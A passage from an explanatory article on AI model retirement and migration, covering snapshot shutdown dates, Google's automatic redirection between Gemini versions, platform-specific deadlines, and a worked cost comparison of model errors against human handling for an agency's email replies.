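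A snapshot protects a customer from changes only until its retirement date. Claude Sonnet 4.5's snapshot from September 2025 stopped working on November 30, 2026, 14 months after its release. Customers can't always rely on published minimum notice periods. In October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots, although its policy is now to give at least six months for general models.

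Google's approach keeps the customer's software running but may switch it to a model the customer hasn't tested. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 and by October 8 was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so anyone who had spent September testing 3.7 had to start again. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon will start going to Carbon nine weeks after Argon's release. Argon and Carbon have the same token prices, but according to Releasebot, Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, which raises the cost and the waiting time.

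For a hobbyist's website, an automatic switch to another model is better than an error message. A hospital or a bank might prefer the error, because people notice immediately when a program stops, while a slight change in the model could go unnoticed for months. Gemini API customers who don't want the automatic switch have to check when Google will make it and move to a new model before then.

The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms, and the date that applies to a customer is the one for the platform that bills them. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock or to the version Google manages, because Amazon and Google set their own. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a thread on Google's forum, a customer asked why one Google platform listed no shutdown date for a model while another listed October 20, 2026.

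The recommended replacement can also change before the deadline. When Private DevOps wrote its guide in mid-2026, OpenAI was directing GPT-5 users to GPT-5.5. By November it was directing them to GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Sol had already come out on November 17, according to endoflife.date, which tracks software lifetimes. A customer who waits for the final recommendation will have very little time to test it.

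### When the earlier model is going anyway

If the vendor is withdrawing the earlier model, users will have to switch even if the new one does worse in tests. Testing can still show which replacement would do the least damage and which tasks need extra protection.

The most urgent job is to record what the earlier model does while it still works. The agency can run its 200 test emails through it five times and keep the 1,000 replies. Without these replies, which nobody can produce after the retirement date, the agency couldn't tell whether a later complaint described a real regression. Anthropic's 60 days' notice leaves little time to spare, since Tursio needed a couple of months for its first change of model.

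The vendor's recommended replacement is only one candidate. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 to users of Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.8 will remain available until at least May 28, 2027 and may need fewer changes to existing prompts. Choosing Opus 4.8 would probably mean switching again within a year or so, while Opus 5.5 will remain available until at least September 22, 2027. Another vendor's model is also worth testing, because the customer has to do much of the work of switching anyway. Large customers can ask OpenAI about dedicated capacity, which in some cases keeps a model running for them after its shutdown date.

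If every candidate is worse at one kind of task, people can take that task back. The agency's new model failed on half of the deposit disputes, at $400 per failure, so its mistakes cost an average of $200 per dispute, compared with $150 for the earlier model. If an experienced employee can write the reply in half an hour, at a cost of $20, that is cheaper than either model unless the employee also gets about a third of the replies wrong. With 20 disputes in every 1,000 emails, the employee would spend ten hours on them. The agency would have saved money this way even with the earlier model.
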